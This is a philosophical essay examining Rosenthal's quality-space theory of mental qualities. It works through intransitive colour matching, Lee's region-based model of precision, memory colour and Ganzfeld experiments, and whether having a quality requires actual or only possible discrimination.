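Rosenthal must allow that two stimuli may produce different mental qualities even when a perceiver cannot tell them apart. Suppose she cannot tell stimulus 10 from 11, or 11 from 12, but can tell 10 from 12. If stimuli she cannot tell apart always produced the same quality, 10 and 11 would produce the same quality, and so would 11 and 12. Then 10 and 12 would also produce the same quality. But she can tell 10 from 12, and Rosenthal cannot give up the claim that discriminable stimuli produce different qualities.

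Young and colleagues say that indistinguishable wavelength mixtures have identical positions and produce identical qualities. This cannot be true of every matching pair, because sameness is transitive and matching is not always. They mention that discriminability is intransitive, but that is less troubling. It is not odd that the woman can tell 11 from 14 and 14 from 12, but not 11 from 12. Intransitive matching is more troubling because we expect matching to be transitive, as sameness is. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* describes this expectation as a strong intuition and traces arguments against it back at least to Henri Poincaré in 1902.

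Goodman's remedy is to give two stimuli the same position only if they match exactly the same stimuli. Light 10 matches 10 and 11, light 11 matches 10, 11 and 12, light 12 matches 11 and 12, and light 14 matches only itself. These lists all differ, so the four lights have four different positions.

Now add a light, 11′, that has a different mixture of wavelengths from 11 but behaves exactly like it in every comparison. The five lights still have only four positions:

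| Light | Lights it matches | Position | Mental quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, 11, 11′ | *a* | *a** |
| 11 | 10, 11, 11′, 12 | *b* | *b** |
| 11′ | 10, 11, 11′, 12 | *b* | *b** |
| 12 | 11, 11′, 12 | *c* | *c** |
| 14 | 14 | *d* | *d** |

The map from lights to positions is many-to-one, since 11 and 11′ both go to *b*, and the map from positions to qualities is one-to-one. Two positions match if and only if the lights in them do, whichever lights we pick. Suppose that *x* and *x*′ share a position, that *y* and *y*′ share a position, and that *x* matches *y*. Then *x*′ matches *y*, because *x*′ matches everything that *x* matches, and so *y*′ matches *x*′, because *y*′ matches everything that *y* matches.

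The positions in the example also depend on which lights the experimenter uses. If the experimenter removed 12, then 10 and 11 would match exactly the same lights and would share a position. But removing a light doesn't change the woman's mental qualities. The remedy must therefore include every stimulus she could perceive, and a new comparison may show that two lights that seem to be metamers are not. The table also doesn't show on which side of the other lights 14 belongs. To find out, the experimenter needs a light of 13, which the woman would match with both 12 and 14.

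Working outward by JNDs gives a different result from Goodman's rule. Starting from 10, the experimenter would go to 12 and then to 14, and would never give 11 a position. If he had started from 11 and had lights of every intensity, he would have gone to 13 and 15. Rosenthal also cites Goodman's proof that being just noticeably different is not always symmetrical. Among the four lights, for example, the first one above 11 that the subject can tell from it is 14, but the first one below 14 that she can tell from it is 12.

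Rosenthal regards such irregularities as normal in very fine measurements and says there are standard ways to adjust for them. He also allows that a stimulus can belong to two sets of indiscriminable stimuli, as 11 belongs with 10 and also with 12. To represent this, he adapts a technique of Lee's and treats qualities as tiny regions of the space instead of points. For example, one could give each light an interval that extends 1 unit on either side of its intensity and excludes the end points. Light 10 would have the interval from 9 to 11, light 11 the interval from 10 to 12, and light 12 the interval from 11 to 13. Two intervals overlap exactly when their lights differ by less than 2, which is when she matches the lights. Overlap is not transitive, so the contradiction does not arise.

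Both methods imply that lights 10 and 11 differ in quality, even though the woman could never tell them apart side by side. She could discover this difference only by comparing each with 12. If the intensity of the lights could vary continuously, every intensity would match a slightly different range of others, so there would be infinitely many qualities. This is hard to reconcile with Rosenthal's argument that we have no reason to posit differences beyond the finest discriminations a person can make. He could reply that comparing both lights with a third is a way of discriminating them, but this extends "discrimination" beyond the JND test, in which a person compares two stimuli directly.

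Chains of matches that end in a mismatch may also be less common than philosophers assume. *Fechnerian Scaling* (2021) treats the place where a stimulus appears as part of its identity, so a light on the left is a different stimulus from an otherwise identical light on the right. It gives a theorem that such chains are impossible in any space that meets two conditions, well-matchedness and regularity. In a well-matched space, every stimulus has a counterpart in every other place, and the two match each other.

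The theorem does not show that real perceivers meet both conditions, and the woman in the example cannot meet both. Her case depends on the loose sense of a match that the JND procedure uses, in which she matches any two lights that she cannot tell apart. If the match for a light on the left were instead the one light on the right that looked most like it, she might match 10 only with 10, and no chain would begin.

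### Whether the match is true by construction

The theorist posits a perceiver's mental qualities rather than measuring them, assigning one to each position in the discrimination space and keeping the same arrangement. If the perceiver learns to tell two more greys apart, the theorist adds a position to the discrimination space and a quality to the mental quality space. A critic can reasonably say that the two spaces match only because one was copied from the other. The perceiver's reports could not settle the matter, since on Rosenthal's view only discrimination can check them.

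Kleiner and Ludwig give the critic a more precise argument. They argue that a structure doesn't belong to conscious experience just because its elements correspond to aspects of experience and its axioms are true of them, since these conditions are too easy to satisfy. If one measure of the distance between experiences meets them, so does that measure multiplied by any positive number. Even incompatible structures can meet them for the same set of experiences.

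They therefore require something in experience to correspond to the structure itself and to change if and only if a change in experience fails to preserve the structure. They discuss conscious experience, but the point also applies to mental qualities that are not conscious. A theorist who claims that the quality *b** is itself between *a** and *c**, and not just written between them in a table, should say what makes this true of the woman's states.

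The best answer is that her states exist whether or not anyone maps them, and that her discriminations limit what those states can be like. Clark argues from the limited capacity of a channel to carry information. If lights of 10 and 12 put her in exactly the same state at some stage between her eye and her response, no later stage could recover the difference between them. Her internal states must therefore differ at least as much as her discriminations require, and this claim goes beyond describing her behaviour.

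Clark's main example is Thomas Young's inference from colour mixing to three types of receptor, which physiologists later identified as three types of cone. Young and colleagues call it a coincidence that the number of cone types matches the number of colour dimensions. They point out that several types of receptor contribute to the single dimension of warmth and cold. But this shows only that receptor types can outnumber dimensions. Colour's three dimensions require three independent signals, which fewer than three types of cone could not supply, so the match is not merely a coincidence.

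The extrapolation to mental qualities could also be wrong, so it is not true by definition. *Just noticeable differences* cites evidence that people with absolute pitch can identify perhaps 100 pitches but can discriminate many thousands, and raises the question of whether fine discrimination misleads us about the precision of our perceptual representations. If the woman could tell two tones apart by responding to the change between them, without having a different quality for each, the JND procedure would find more qualities than she has. Rosenthal could rule this out by defining a mental quality as whatever corresponds to a position in the discrimination space, but then the match would be true by definition.

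Clark's argument is much better at showing that her states differ than at showing that they resemble one another in the right pattern. Four arbitrary codes would distinguish the four positions even if the code for 10 were more like the code for 14 than the code for 11.

Her mistakes are evidence against codes of that kind. She confuses 10 with 11 but never with 14, as one would expect if a little noise in her visual system could turn the state for 10 into the state for 11 but not the state for 14. The pattern of JNDs is therefore some evidence that neighbouring qualities resemble each other. But it doesn't help much with colours as far apart as red, orange and green, which she never confuses. To show that red* is more like orange* than like green*, a theorist still has to count the JNDs between the colours or ask her which look more alike.

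## Whether the two spaces match

A theorist who assigns one mental quality to each position in the discrimination space could be wrong about a person's states in several ways. The person might tell stimuli apart without having a separate quality for each one. She might have qualities that correspond to no single position. And the quality a stimulus produces might depend on what surrounds it or on what she knows about it.

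### Responding to edges

In 2017, the philosopher Joshua Gert argued, largely on empirical grounds, that a homomorphism between the two spaces is not the best explanation of how people tell perceptible properties apart. His alternative emphasises visual discontinuities, the edges where one colour changes to another.

The woman could then tell two adjacent grey cards apart without having a separate quality for each, which was the worry about testing JNDs with adjacent samples. If her visual system responded more strongly to bigger steps, it could also register how much lighter one card was than the other, but not how light either card was.

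Human vision does use mechanisms of roughly this kind. *Memory modulates color appearance* (Hansen, Olkkonen and colleagues, 2006) mentions some that compute the ratio of the cones' responses on either side of an edge. It also mentions others that average colour over larger regions of the image, so human vision probably doesn't rely on edges alone.

Edge detection would easily explain why the woman matched a light of 10 with 11, and 11 with 12, but not 10 with 12. If her visual system responds only to steps of 2 or more, she matches two lights when it detects no edge between them, whether or not they produce the same quality. Gert objects that the homomorphism thesis can explain such cases only by adding an empirical hypothesis with no independent support. Presumably the hypothesis is that the three lights produce three different qualities, and that the differences between neighbours are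 too small for her to use.

In Raffman's experiment, subjects judged two patches identical but adjusted a disc in a way that followed the difference between them. Edge detection predicts much the same result, so the experiment gives a defender little support. Suppose the woman accepts any disc that differs from a patch by less than 2. Her settings will fall between 8 and 12 for a patch of 10, averaging about 10, and will average about 11 for a patch of 11. Her average setting will therefore move with the patch even if she has no separate quality for each patch.

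Gert also appeals to evidence that the visual system has a limited range of responses and reallocates them as conditions change, which lets it discriminate a wider range of stimuli. Suppose a system has only ten responses. In a dim room it uses them for intensities of 1, 2, 3, up to 10, and in sunlight it uses the same ten for 100, 200, 300, up to 1,000. Over a day, the system can discriminate twenty intensities with ten responses. If mental qualities depend on these responses, a theorist who pooled the results from the dim room and the sunlight would posit twice as many qualities as there are.

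Rosenthal has a partial answer, since he tests one person at a time and expects her repertoire of qualities to vary slightly over time. A theorist could therefore build a separate space for each light level her eyes have adapted to. But in this example she has the same ten qualities indoors and outdoors, and only the stimuli they go with change. This is awkward for Rosenthal's view that a quality is individuated by a particular stimulus and its neighbours, because the third response goes with an intensity of 3 indoors and 300 outdoors.

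The defender could reply that intensity was the wrong property to consider. Gert also points out that people are much better at detecting changes in relative luminance than in absolute luminance. Luminance is, roughly, how much light reaches the eye from a surface. Suppose a grey card has a luminance of 20 and the white table under it has a luminance of 40. If someone dims the lamp by half, these fall to 10 and 20, but the card still has half the luminance of the table. A visual system that responds to ratios across edges will register little change. If the woman had a separate quality for each absolute luminance, both qualities would change, and we would expect her to notice.

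She can tell from the ratio that the card reflects half as much light as the table. If her grey* quality corresponds to the proportion of light a surface reflects, it should stay the same when the lamp dims. In that case, evidence that people are more sensitive to ratios counts against a match with luminance, but not against a match with perceptible greys.

This still leaves Gert's suggestion that vision registers differences without registering each of the things that differ. He says this would encode sensory information more efficiently. A plain white wall is the same almost everywhere, so a system that recorded only its edges would have much less to record. Efficiency supports his suggestion only modestly, though, because a system that records less may also be able to do less.

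The woman can pick out tomatoes on one day and oranges on another. An edge mechanism could do this by comparing each fruit with the table. But if she can recognise the fruit on any table, her visual system must combine the contrast at the fruit's edge with information about the rest of the scene. The resulting state would correspond to the fruit's colour and not just to its contrast with one background, as defenders need a mental quality to do.

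So Gert's challenge is most serious for the finest discriminations. The woman can probably tell many more greys apart side by side than she could recognise one at a time, so JNDs between adjacent samples may overstate how many qualities she has. Her qualities could still match the colours she can recognise against varied backgrounds, but finding that match would require a test that separates the samples.

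### Regions instead of points

If Gert is right, there may be too few qualities to match the positions, but Lee (2021) argues in *Modeling Mental Qualities* that there are too many. A person who looks straight at a crimson object sees it as crimson, but when it is in her peripheral vision, she sees it only as red. Her peripheral experience leaves open which shade of red the object is, rather than presenting a different shade, and Lee describes this experience as less precise.

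Imprecision differs from noise. Lee imagines that Achilles looks at the same scarlet chip several times and experiences scarlet, then crimson, then vermilion. His experiences are precise, but his visual system is noisy. Zagreus sees the chip exactly the same way every time, but as other people see it out of the corner of the eye. His experiences are imprecise, though his visual system has almost no noise. If each experience were a bullet hole in a target, noise would correspond to how widely the holes are scattered, and imprecision to how big each hole is.

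Lee represents a quality by a region of quality space, whereas other models usually represent it by a point. The region contains all the shades compatible with the experience, so a less precise quality has a larger region. Regions can represent peripheral red, which has no single hue. A point would assign it one, even if the space had an extra dimension for precision.

Suppose there are five shades of red, numbered 1 to 5 from bluish to orangish, and that crimson is shade 2. A crimson apple produces a quality with the region {2} when seen directly and one with the region {1, 2, 3} when seen peripherally. To say how similar these qualities are, Lee needs a measure of the distance between regions. The average distance between their shades is unsuitable because it would make peripheral red differ from itself. Its three shades form nine ordered pairs, and the average distance across those pairs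 is 8/9 instead of 0.

Lee avoids this by treating the shades that two regions share differently from those that belong to only one. For regions *A* and *B*, let *A* ∖ *B* be the part of *A* outside *B*, *A* ∪ *B* the two regions together, |*A*| the number of shades in *A*, and avg the average distance between the shades in two regions. The qualitative distance is then

qual(*A*, *B*) = [avg(*A*, *B* ∖ *A*) × |*B* ∖ *A*| + avg(*B*, *A* ∖ *B*) × |*A* ∖ *B*|] / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

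Let *A* be peripheral red and *B* be crimson. Crimson has no shades outside peripheral red, so the first term is zero. Peripheral red has two shades outside crimson, each at a distance of 1 from crimson, and the two regions together contain three shades, so the distance between them is 2/3. The distance from peripheral red to itself is now 0, as it should be. A precise experience of shade 3 is at a distance of 1 from crimson, so it is less like crimson in hue than peripheral red is.

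In another respect, though, shade 3 is more like crimson than peripheral red is, because the two qualities are equally precise. Lee measures this kind of similarity by dividing the size of the smaller region by the size of the larger. The result is 1 for crimson and shade 3 but 1/3 for crimson and peripheral red. Lee doubts that there is any objective way to combine the two measures.

Lee leaves open which regions correspond to genuine qualities. One possible rule is that a region must be in one piece, which would exclude a quality that represented something as either crimson or aquamarine but nothing in between. A stricter rule would allow only regions that extend equally far in every direction, but this would exclude a colour experience that was precise in hue and imprecise in brightness. Even if regions must be in one piece, the five shades of red yield fifteen possible regions, so there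 could be fifteen qualities for five perceptible shades.

Lee concludes that the mental space and the space of perceptible properties are not isomorphic, because experiences vary in precision and colours do not. An apple has an exact shade whether or not anyone sees which one it is. Colours do vary in specificity, since red is a less specific property than crimson, and someone might object that this is the counterpart of precision. Lee replies that mental qualities vary in specificity too. An experience of crimson and an experience of scarlet are both experiences of red, and each is still perfectly precise. Mental qualities therefore have a kind of structure, precision, that colours lack.

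One could doubt Lee's starting point, since it rests on how peripheral experience seems to the person who has it. *Enhanced memory colour in peripheral vision* (Metzger, Valsecchi and Toscani 2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which observers often failed to notice when more than 90 per cent of their peripheral vision had lost its colour. People who can miss so large a change may be poor judges of how precisely they see red there. But Lee also has evidence from discrimination. People need larger differences to tell colours apart in peripheral vision, which fits Lee's prediction that two stimuli will be harder to tell apart the more their regions overlap.

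That prediction extends to chains of matches that end in a mismatch. Lee proposes that the chance of such a chain depends on the product of three numbers: the overlap between the first and second regions, the overlap between the second and third, and one minus the overlap between the first and third. For the intervals assigned earlier to lights of 10, 11 and 12, these numbers are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so the product is 1/4. In the original example the woman always matched neighbouring lights, so the chance should have been 1. Lee does not claim that the formula gives exact probabilities, but it suggests a way to estimate the size of a region from a person's mistakes.

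Rosenthal uses regions for overlapping sets of matching stimuli, and also for Lee's reason. In his version, a quality is maximally precise if it lets a person discriminate a single set of matching stimuli, and less precise if it lets her pick out only a group of such sets. He adds that a quality's precision in discrimination can differ from how precisely it appears in consciousness. He also puts regions in the space of stimuli and carries them over to the space of qualities.

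This makes the two spaces look alike again, but the regions mean different things. A region in Lee's mental space belongs to a single quality that leaves several shades open, whereas one in the stimulus space groups several lights. Each of those lights has a definite intensity, even if the regions in the two spaces have the same shape.

The defender could instead build a separate pair of spaces for each way of viewing the stimuli. If the experimenter ran the JND procedure with the woman's gaze fixed to one side, he would find fewer positions, and a quality such as peripheral red could correspond to one of them. He could then relate the peripheral space to the central one through an experiment Lee suggests, in which people compare a chip they see directly with others they see peripherally. The spaces would then match within each viewing condition. Lee rules out a single one-to-one match between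 all of a person's qualities and all the perceptible shades. The most precise qualities could still have the same similarities as the shades they represent, with the less precise ones added.

### Grey bananas

Even if both spaces have the right structure, a stimulus could still produce the wrong quality. Hansen and colleagues tested whether knowing an object's usual colour changes how it looks. They showed 14 observers photographs of seven kinds of fruit on a grey background and had them adjust each fruit's colour until it looked grey. In separate trials, the observers adjusted the colour until the fruit looked natural.

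On average, observers set the banana slightly bluish to make it look grey. Hansen and colleagues inferred that a banana that was actually grey still looked a little yellow, so observers had to add blue to cancel the yellow. The observers also adjusted plain discs and patches of random noise, which have no usual colour, and these settings did not differ significantly from true grey.

The researchers measured the effect by dividing how far people had moved each fruit past grey by the distance from grey to the fruit's natural colour. If a natural banana were 100 units from grey on the yellow side, an effect of 8 per cent would mean people set the "grey" banana 8 units to the blue side. The effect ranged from 4 to 13 per cent across the fruits, with a mean of 8.23 per cent. According to Hansen and colleagues, this was three to five times the smallest difference people could discriminate. All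 14 observers showed the effect.

Valenti and Firestone (2019), in *Finding the "odd one out"*, argue that knowledge may have changed people's answers without changing what they saw. The word "grey" covers warm and cool greys, and someone making sure that no yellow is left in a banana might adjust it slightly too far towards blue. They also find the effect implausibly large. Olkkonen, Hansen and Gegenfurtner (2008), in *Color appearance of familiar objects*, had found in follow-up work that it was stronger for more natural-looking stimuli, and Valenti and Firestone cite their estimate of 22 per cent for photographs of bananas. A grey banana would then look more than a fifth as colourful as a real one, but most people shown a picture of a grey banana would just call it grey.

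A simpler test has some of the same problems. In *An Easy Way to Show Memory Color Effects*, Witzel (2016) asked people which of two bananas was grey. They tended to choose a bluish banana over the grey one, but did not do this with discs. Valenti and Firestone instead asked people which of several objects looked most different from the others, so nobody had to name a colour. If a grey banana looks yellowish, it should stand out from a grey disc and a suitably bluish banana, which should both look grey. People should see this at once, though it is hard to work out by reasoning. Across four experiments that used this and other comparisons, the effects disappeared or reversed.

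Later results suggest that the effect depends on how well people can see. Metzger and colleagues used Hansen's method with 12 participants and found an effect around or below zero when people looked directly at the objects, but a positive one when the objects were 10 degrees to the side. Cohen, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Top-down knowledge can affect perception when the input is ambiguous*, printed familiar objects in grey on poster paper. They report no effect in bright light and a very strong one in dim light, where observers said the objects looked coloured.

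*A Bayesian Model of the Memory Colour Effect* offers an explanation. On this model, the colour a person sees is a weighted average of the colour her eyes deliver and the colour she expects. If the two have variances *s*² and *p*², the weight of the expected colour is

*w* = (1/*p*²) / (1/*p*² + 1/*s*²).

If the expectation is 11 times as variable as the sensory signal, its weight is 1/12, or about 8 per cent. If poor viewing makes the signal five times as variable as before, the expectation's weight rises to 5/16, or about 31 per cent. The model therefore predicts a larger effect in dim light and in peripheral vision, as these experimenters found.

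People who can barely see a colour may rely more on what they know when they answer. Better evidence that the effect changes how things look comes from *Chromatic adaptation from achromatic stimuli with implied color*, a 2019 study of aftereffects. Participants looked at grey images of things with a typical colour and then judged plain geometric shapes. The grey images biased how the shapes looked, much as real colours would. The shapes had no usual colour for people to rely on, so it is harder to attribute this result to the way they answered. The effect seems doubtful when someone looks straight at a banana in good light, but more likely to be real when she can't see it well.

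### The repertoire and the occasion

If the memory colour effect is only an effect on judgement, it does not threaten quality-space theory. But other effects raise the same problem and are hard to explain that way. In simultaneous contrast, a surface looks different because of the colour around it, so a grey card on a green background looks slightly pink. In assimilation, a colour looks more like its surroundings. Valenti and Firestone illustrate this with the Munker illusion, in which differently coloured stripes across two identical teal ovals make one look purplish and the other greenish. When a third oval that really is purple appears next to them, the greenish-looking one stands out immediately, so the illusion passes the test that memory colours failed.

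The two ovals are the same colour, but they put the viewer in states with different qualities. This couldn't happen if each perceptible colour always produced the quality with the corresponding position. Rosenthal replies that he aims to describe a person's repertoire, which consists of all the mental qualities she can have, rather than to explain why a particular quality occurs on a particular occasion. The viewer also has the purplish* quality produced by the teal oval when she looks at something purplish in ordinary conditions, so the illusion adds no new quality to her repertoire.

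Hansen's results support Rosenthal's claim that JND tests can avoid memory colours. Discs and noise patches produced no significant shift, and an experimenter mapping a quality space would normally use samples like these. Contrast is harder to avoid, because every sample appears against some background. Using isolated lights would eliminate contrast, but it would also leave brown* out of the repertoire, since brown needs a bright surround. The experimenter therefore has to test samples in many surroundings and combine the results.

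A grey card on green and a pinkish card on grey might produce the same quality, so when combining the results, the experimenter must compare samples across surroundings to avoid counting that quality twice. He also can't treat the card's own colour as the only relevant property of the stimulus. If Gert is right about the importance of edges, contrast is an ordinary result of how colour vision works rather than a special effect that disturbs it.

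These tests may also miss some qualities. One possible case is the reddish green that people reported when experimenters held an image still on the retina, since no ordinary surface seems to produce it. Rosenthal could add it to the repertoire by counting the unusual display as a stimulus and testing what people can discriminate from it. But if a quality could occur only in an afterimage or a dream, no test with stimuli would find it, and the repertoire would be incomplete.

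No single version of the match is therefore safe from all these objections. Gert's objection allows a match between qualities and the colours a person can recognise in varied surroundings, but perhaps not between qualities and all the colours that person can tell apart side by side. Lee's allows a match for the most precise qualities, or within each viewing condition. Contrast and memory colour are compatible with a match between the repertoire of qualities and the discriminable colours, but they rule out the claim that each colour always produces its own quality.

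Rosenthal's reply to the context effects also requires a quality to remain the same quality when it misleads someone. If a grey banana in dim light puts the woman in a yellow* state, that state does not help her pick out anything yellow. It can be yellow* only because of what states of that kind let her do at other times.

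## Whether discrimination must be taking place

On the actual-discrimination reading, a state can't be yellow* because of what similar states let the woman do at other times. It has to be at work now. The reading has a strong form and a weak form:

- In the strong form, a state has a mental quality at a given time only if the perceiver is then using it to tell one stimulus from another.
- In the weak form, a state has a mental quality at a given time only if a stimulus is then causing it.

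When the woman picks tomatoes out of a bowl of oranges, her visual state meets both conditions. When she stands so close to a red wall that she sees nothing else, the wall causes her state, but she isn't distinguishing it from anything, so her state meets only the weak condition. When she dreams of a tomato, her state meets neither. The weak condition has little to do with discrimination, and even a switched-on camera meets it.

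Neither form seems to have a defender. Rosenthal comes closest when he writes that perceiving a stimulus "consists in perceptually discriminating that type of stimulus from its nearby perceptible neighbors". But this is a claim about perceiving, and a state might have a mental quality when the person in it is not perceiving anything. He also probably means that the woman is in a state she would not have been in if the tomato had been a slightly different red, not that she is comparing it with other reds. The nearest neighbours of the tomato's red are reds she can only just tell from it, and there are probably none in her kitchen.

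The philosopher Susanna Schellenberg holds the related view that anyone who perceives a particular thing discriminates it and singles it out. A critic can object that people see uniform fields of colour, which contain nothing to single out. Schellenberg replies that nobody can see such a field, because exposure to one produces a sense of blindness. Her view is about perceiving rather than mental qualities, but her reply suggests the best argument for the strong form. If colours disappear when there is nothing to discriminate them from, perhaps a state has a colour quality only while someone is using it to discriminate.

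### Vision without contrast

Mind Hacks' *ganzfeld hallucinations* (2008) describes a cheap way to make such a field, or Ganzfeld. The person wears half a ping-pong ball over each eye, so that they see only diffuse white light, and listens to white noise through headphones. Wackermann, Pütz and Allefeld's *Ganzfeld-induced hallucinatory experience, its phenomenology and cerebral electrophysiology* (2008) reports that most observers have hallucinations of the kind Rosenthal mentions.

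Colours also fade in a Ganzfeld, which matters more for the strong form. In *The Multifaceted Ganzfeld at the Crossroad Between Visual Perception and Consciousness* (Pistolas, Quétard and colleagues, 2025), people looked at uniform light for 25 minutes. In the first experiment, 28 people faced a curved translucent screen lit from behind in red. In the second, the lights changed colour every five minutes for 45 people. In the third, 67 people sat in an artist's light installation. Participants turned a dial one way when they saw things that were not there and the other way when the colour faded.

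*And then there was light in the Ganzfeld* notes that earlier researchers used confusing terms for this fading, and Pistolas and colleagues separate three kinds. In a fade-out, colour and brightness gradually weaken. In a black-out, the field turns dark grey or black, and in a blank-out it turns light grey or white. The episodes lasted about 11 seconds on average. Participants' eyes moved less than usual during the episodes and in the two seconds before them, and one participant said that the black-outs disappeared when they moved their eyes.

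When someone stares at a scene without moving her eyes, its brightness can take up to several minutes to fade completely. A Ganzfeld fades similarly, towards a dim grey that vision scientists call *Eigengrau*. People differ in how much fading they notice. In *Electrophysiological and phenomenological effects of short-term immersion in an altered sensory environment*, 22 people pressed a button when their perception faded, and those with a faster alpha rhythm, a kind of electrical activity in the brain, reported more fading.

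The strong form implies that the woman's state stops being red* as soon as the wall fills her view. The delay is a problem for this view but does not refute it, because a Ganzfeld may not remove all contrast. A defender could say that she is still comparing the red with what she saw a moment ago, or with her own nose and eyelashes. Pistolas and colleagues point out that people in a Ganzfeld can detect these by moving their eyes.

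A defender will find it harder to explain what people see after the red has gone. In a blank-out, the whole field looks light grey, and the person has as little to compare the grey with as she had to compare the red with. On the strong form, she should have no colour quality at all, but she seems to have gone from red* to grey*. Many people also see shapes and scenes in a Ganzfeld. *Visual hallucinations induced by Ganzflicker and Ganzfeld differ in frequency, complexity* suggests that this happens because early visual areas receive less structured input, and the brain mistakes their noise for a signal. The person is not using these states to tell stimuli apart, since the light is the same everywhere.

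Some reports sound like a complete loss of vision. One participant in Pistolas and colleagues' study said that after looking at a point for too long, "suddenly I did not see anything anymore". But another described the blackouts as moments of "zoning out" and thought they had reported them late. Pistolas and colleagues suggest that such episodes may overlap with mind blanking, in which a person has no thoughts to report. If Rosenthal is right that mental qualities can occur unconsciously, someone who has stopped being aware of the red could still be in a red* state.

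### Contrast or change

A perfect Ganzfeld removes change as well as contrast, because light that is the same everywhere produces the same image however the eyes move. Experiments with stabilised retinal images help separate the two. Our eyes make tiny movements even when we try to keep them still, so the image of an object constantly shifts across the retina. According to *Microsaccades restore the visibility of minute foveal targets*, several groups showed in the 1950s that stationary objects fade from view without eye movements.

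Experimenters can stabilise an image with a system of optical levers that moves the stimulus to cancel out eye movements. According to *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in*, the image gradually fades after a few seconds, and the colour or texture of its surroundings replaces it. If the experimenters stabilise the image completely, for example by projecting the internal structure of the eye onto the retina, it disappears permanently.

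Suppose an experimenter stabilises the retinal image of a red disc on a green background. The disc and the background still send different light to the eye, and the edge between them still falls on the retina, but the disc disappears. So a colour can fade from lack of change even when the contrast stays the same. Since a Ganzfeld also lacks change, the fading there is poor evidence that colours need contrast.

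A defender of the strong form could answer that it requires discrimination, regardless of the contrast in the stimulus. When the disc disappears, the woman can no longer tell it from the background, and she loses red* at the same time. The strong form predicts this, but so does any theory on which red* enables her to tell the disc from the background, since she would lose that ability when she lost the quality. The strong form also has trouble with the green that replaces the disc, which she sees because she is failing to discriminate the disc from its surroundings.

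Researchers can also use a flickering Ganzfeld, in which light flickers across the person's whole view, so the field changes without any contrast between its parts. *The Dynamics of Visual Experience, an EEG Study of Subjective Pattern Formation* reports that people begin to see colours and patterns after several hundred milliseconds to several seconds. They may be discriminating each flash from the interval before it, but this doesn't explain how they use the qualities in the patterns to discriminate anything, since the patterns are in neither the flashes nor the intervals.

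Work with blind patients suggests why change matters. *Subretinal electronic chips allow blind patients to read letters* describes electrodes that repeatedly stimulated the same place on the retina:

| Pulses per second | Time until the percept faded |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 15 seconds |
| 2 | about 2 seconds |
| 10 | about half a second |

The percept faded sooner with more pulses. Each pulse is a change, so this suggests that not every change is enough to keep a percept going. Neurons in the retina are apparently inhibited for a prolonged period after this kind of stimulation, and they may need to recover before they can respond again. With a light-sensitive implant, patients could see gratings and letters continuously, because their eye movements kept shifting the image across the implant.

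Contrast, as well as change, probably helps to keep an image visible. *Finely tuned eye movements enhance visual acuity* reports that none of its participants saw sharp, high-contrast images fade when these were stabilised at the centre of gaze. Fading is more typical of faint, coarse images far from the centre. A sudden noise can also bring back a faded image without altering the image or its contrast with the background, so the causes of fading are not all in the eye.

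Black supports the strong form better than red does. On a standard account of colour vision, a person who has spent a long time in complete darkness sees grey rather than black. She sees black only when there is light next to the dark area or there was light just before. If so, black* depends causally on contrast, and the light that provided the contrast may be gone by the time she sees black. But this is compatible with the view that a state's being black* consists in something other than its current use.

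The grey she sees in the dark, *Eigengrau*, counts against both forms. *Perceptual Categories Derived from Reid's "Common Sense" Philosophy* classifies it as the eye's own uniform level of activity, independent of any stimulus. If her state is grey*, it has a mental quality even though no stimulus is causing it and she is not discriminating between anything.

### One colour for an instant

Suppose the woman is lying awake in the dark when a red light fills her view for a tenth of a second. The flash is too short for its colour to fade, so she sees red even though she has nothing else in view to compare it with.

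A defender of the strong form could say that she is distinguishing the flash from the darkness before it. But she would have distinguished an orange flash from the darkness just as easily. Her success shows that she detected a light, and Rosenthal himself says that detection alone provides little if any information about which type of mental quality a person has. To explain why her state is red* and not orange*, we have to mention colours she is not seeing.

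The same is true when she looks at a tomato on a white table. She is telling red from white, but if the tomato were orange, she would be telling orange from white. If the strong form requires her only to tell the tomato from something, it doesn't determine which quality her state has. If it requires her to tell the tomato from the nearest reds, hardly anything she sees will give her a mental quality, because those reds are rarely in view.

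The defender might reply that a state's position in the quality space determines which quality it has, and that the perceiver's current use of the state determines whether it has a quality at all. This would avoid the problem, but the second requirement needs a justification. The fading experiments do not provide one, since they show at most what a visual system needs to keep producing a state.

The flash is not a problem for the weak form, because the light is causing her state. Afterimages and dreams are more of a problem, because in them she seems to be in a red* state though there is no red stimulus to discriminate.

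A defender could insist that the dreamer only seems to be in a red* state. Rosenthal writes that "it can subjectively appear that one is perceiving something" even when one is not perceiving it. This remark is about how things appear to a person, so it leaves open whether the dreamer's state is red*. He does think that a state's mental quality can differ from how the state appears. He describes experiments in which a picture changed during a rapid eye movement. Some participants who missed the change said they could still see the original item. Rosenthal argues that their perceptual states already reflected the new item, because their visual input now came from it.

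On Rosenthal's view, a person could take herself to be in a red* state when her state is green*. But this gives little help to someone who wants to deny that dreams have mental qualities. In the experiments, the new picture was in front of the participants, which gives a reason to think that their perceptual states differed from what they reported. There is no such reason in a dream. Rosenthal doesn't treat afterimages this way either, since he argues that "red" in "red afterimage" describes the person's visual state.

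### "Enables" and "able to"

Rosenthal's wording mostly counts against the actual-discrimination reading. His word "enables" could fit either a state that a person is using to discriminate or one that is only available for it. But to find out which qualities a person has in her repertoire, he looks for the stimuli that she "is able to discriminate", whether or not she is discriminating them at the time. Young and colleagues likewise say that a creature that discriminates two properties "must be able to be in" two types of state. While the woman looks only at the tomato, she may be in just one of them.

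Young and colleagues also say that perceiving "always involves discrimination", which sounds more like the strong form. But this claim about perceiving doesn't commit them to the same claim about every state that has a mental quality. Perceiving could be the use of an ability that a person has even when she isn't using it, just as having a key enables her to open her front door even when she isn't using the key. It is less clear what she must have while asleep to retain the ability to tell red from orange.

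## Whether the ability to discriminate is enough

Someone who speaks French keeps that ability while asleep. The dispositional reading treats colour vision the same way, so the woman's dream state can be red* even though she is not telling anything apart at the time.

On the most natural reading of Rosenthal, the ability to discriminate is enough. Young and colleagues build a space of "all the discriminations that a particular individual can make", and Rosenthal says his space covers all the mental qualities "available to an individual at a time". Nobody makes millions of discriminations at once, so these spaces can only represent discriminations a person could make. In *Quality-Space Functionalism about Color*, Berger explicitly takes the space to map people's dispositions. Experimenters construct it by showing people samples such as coloured chips, but he thinks it also captures how they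 would discriminate stimuli that nobody has shown them.

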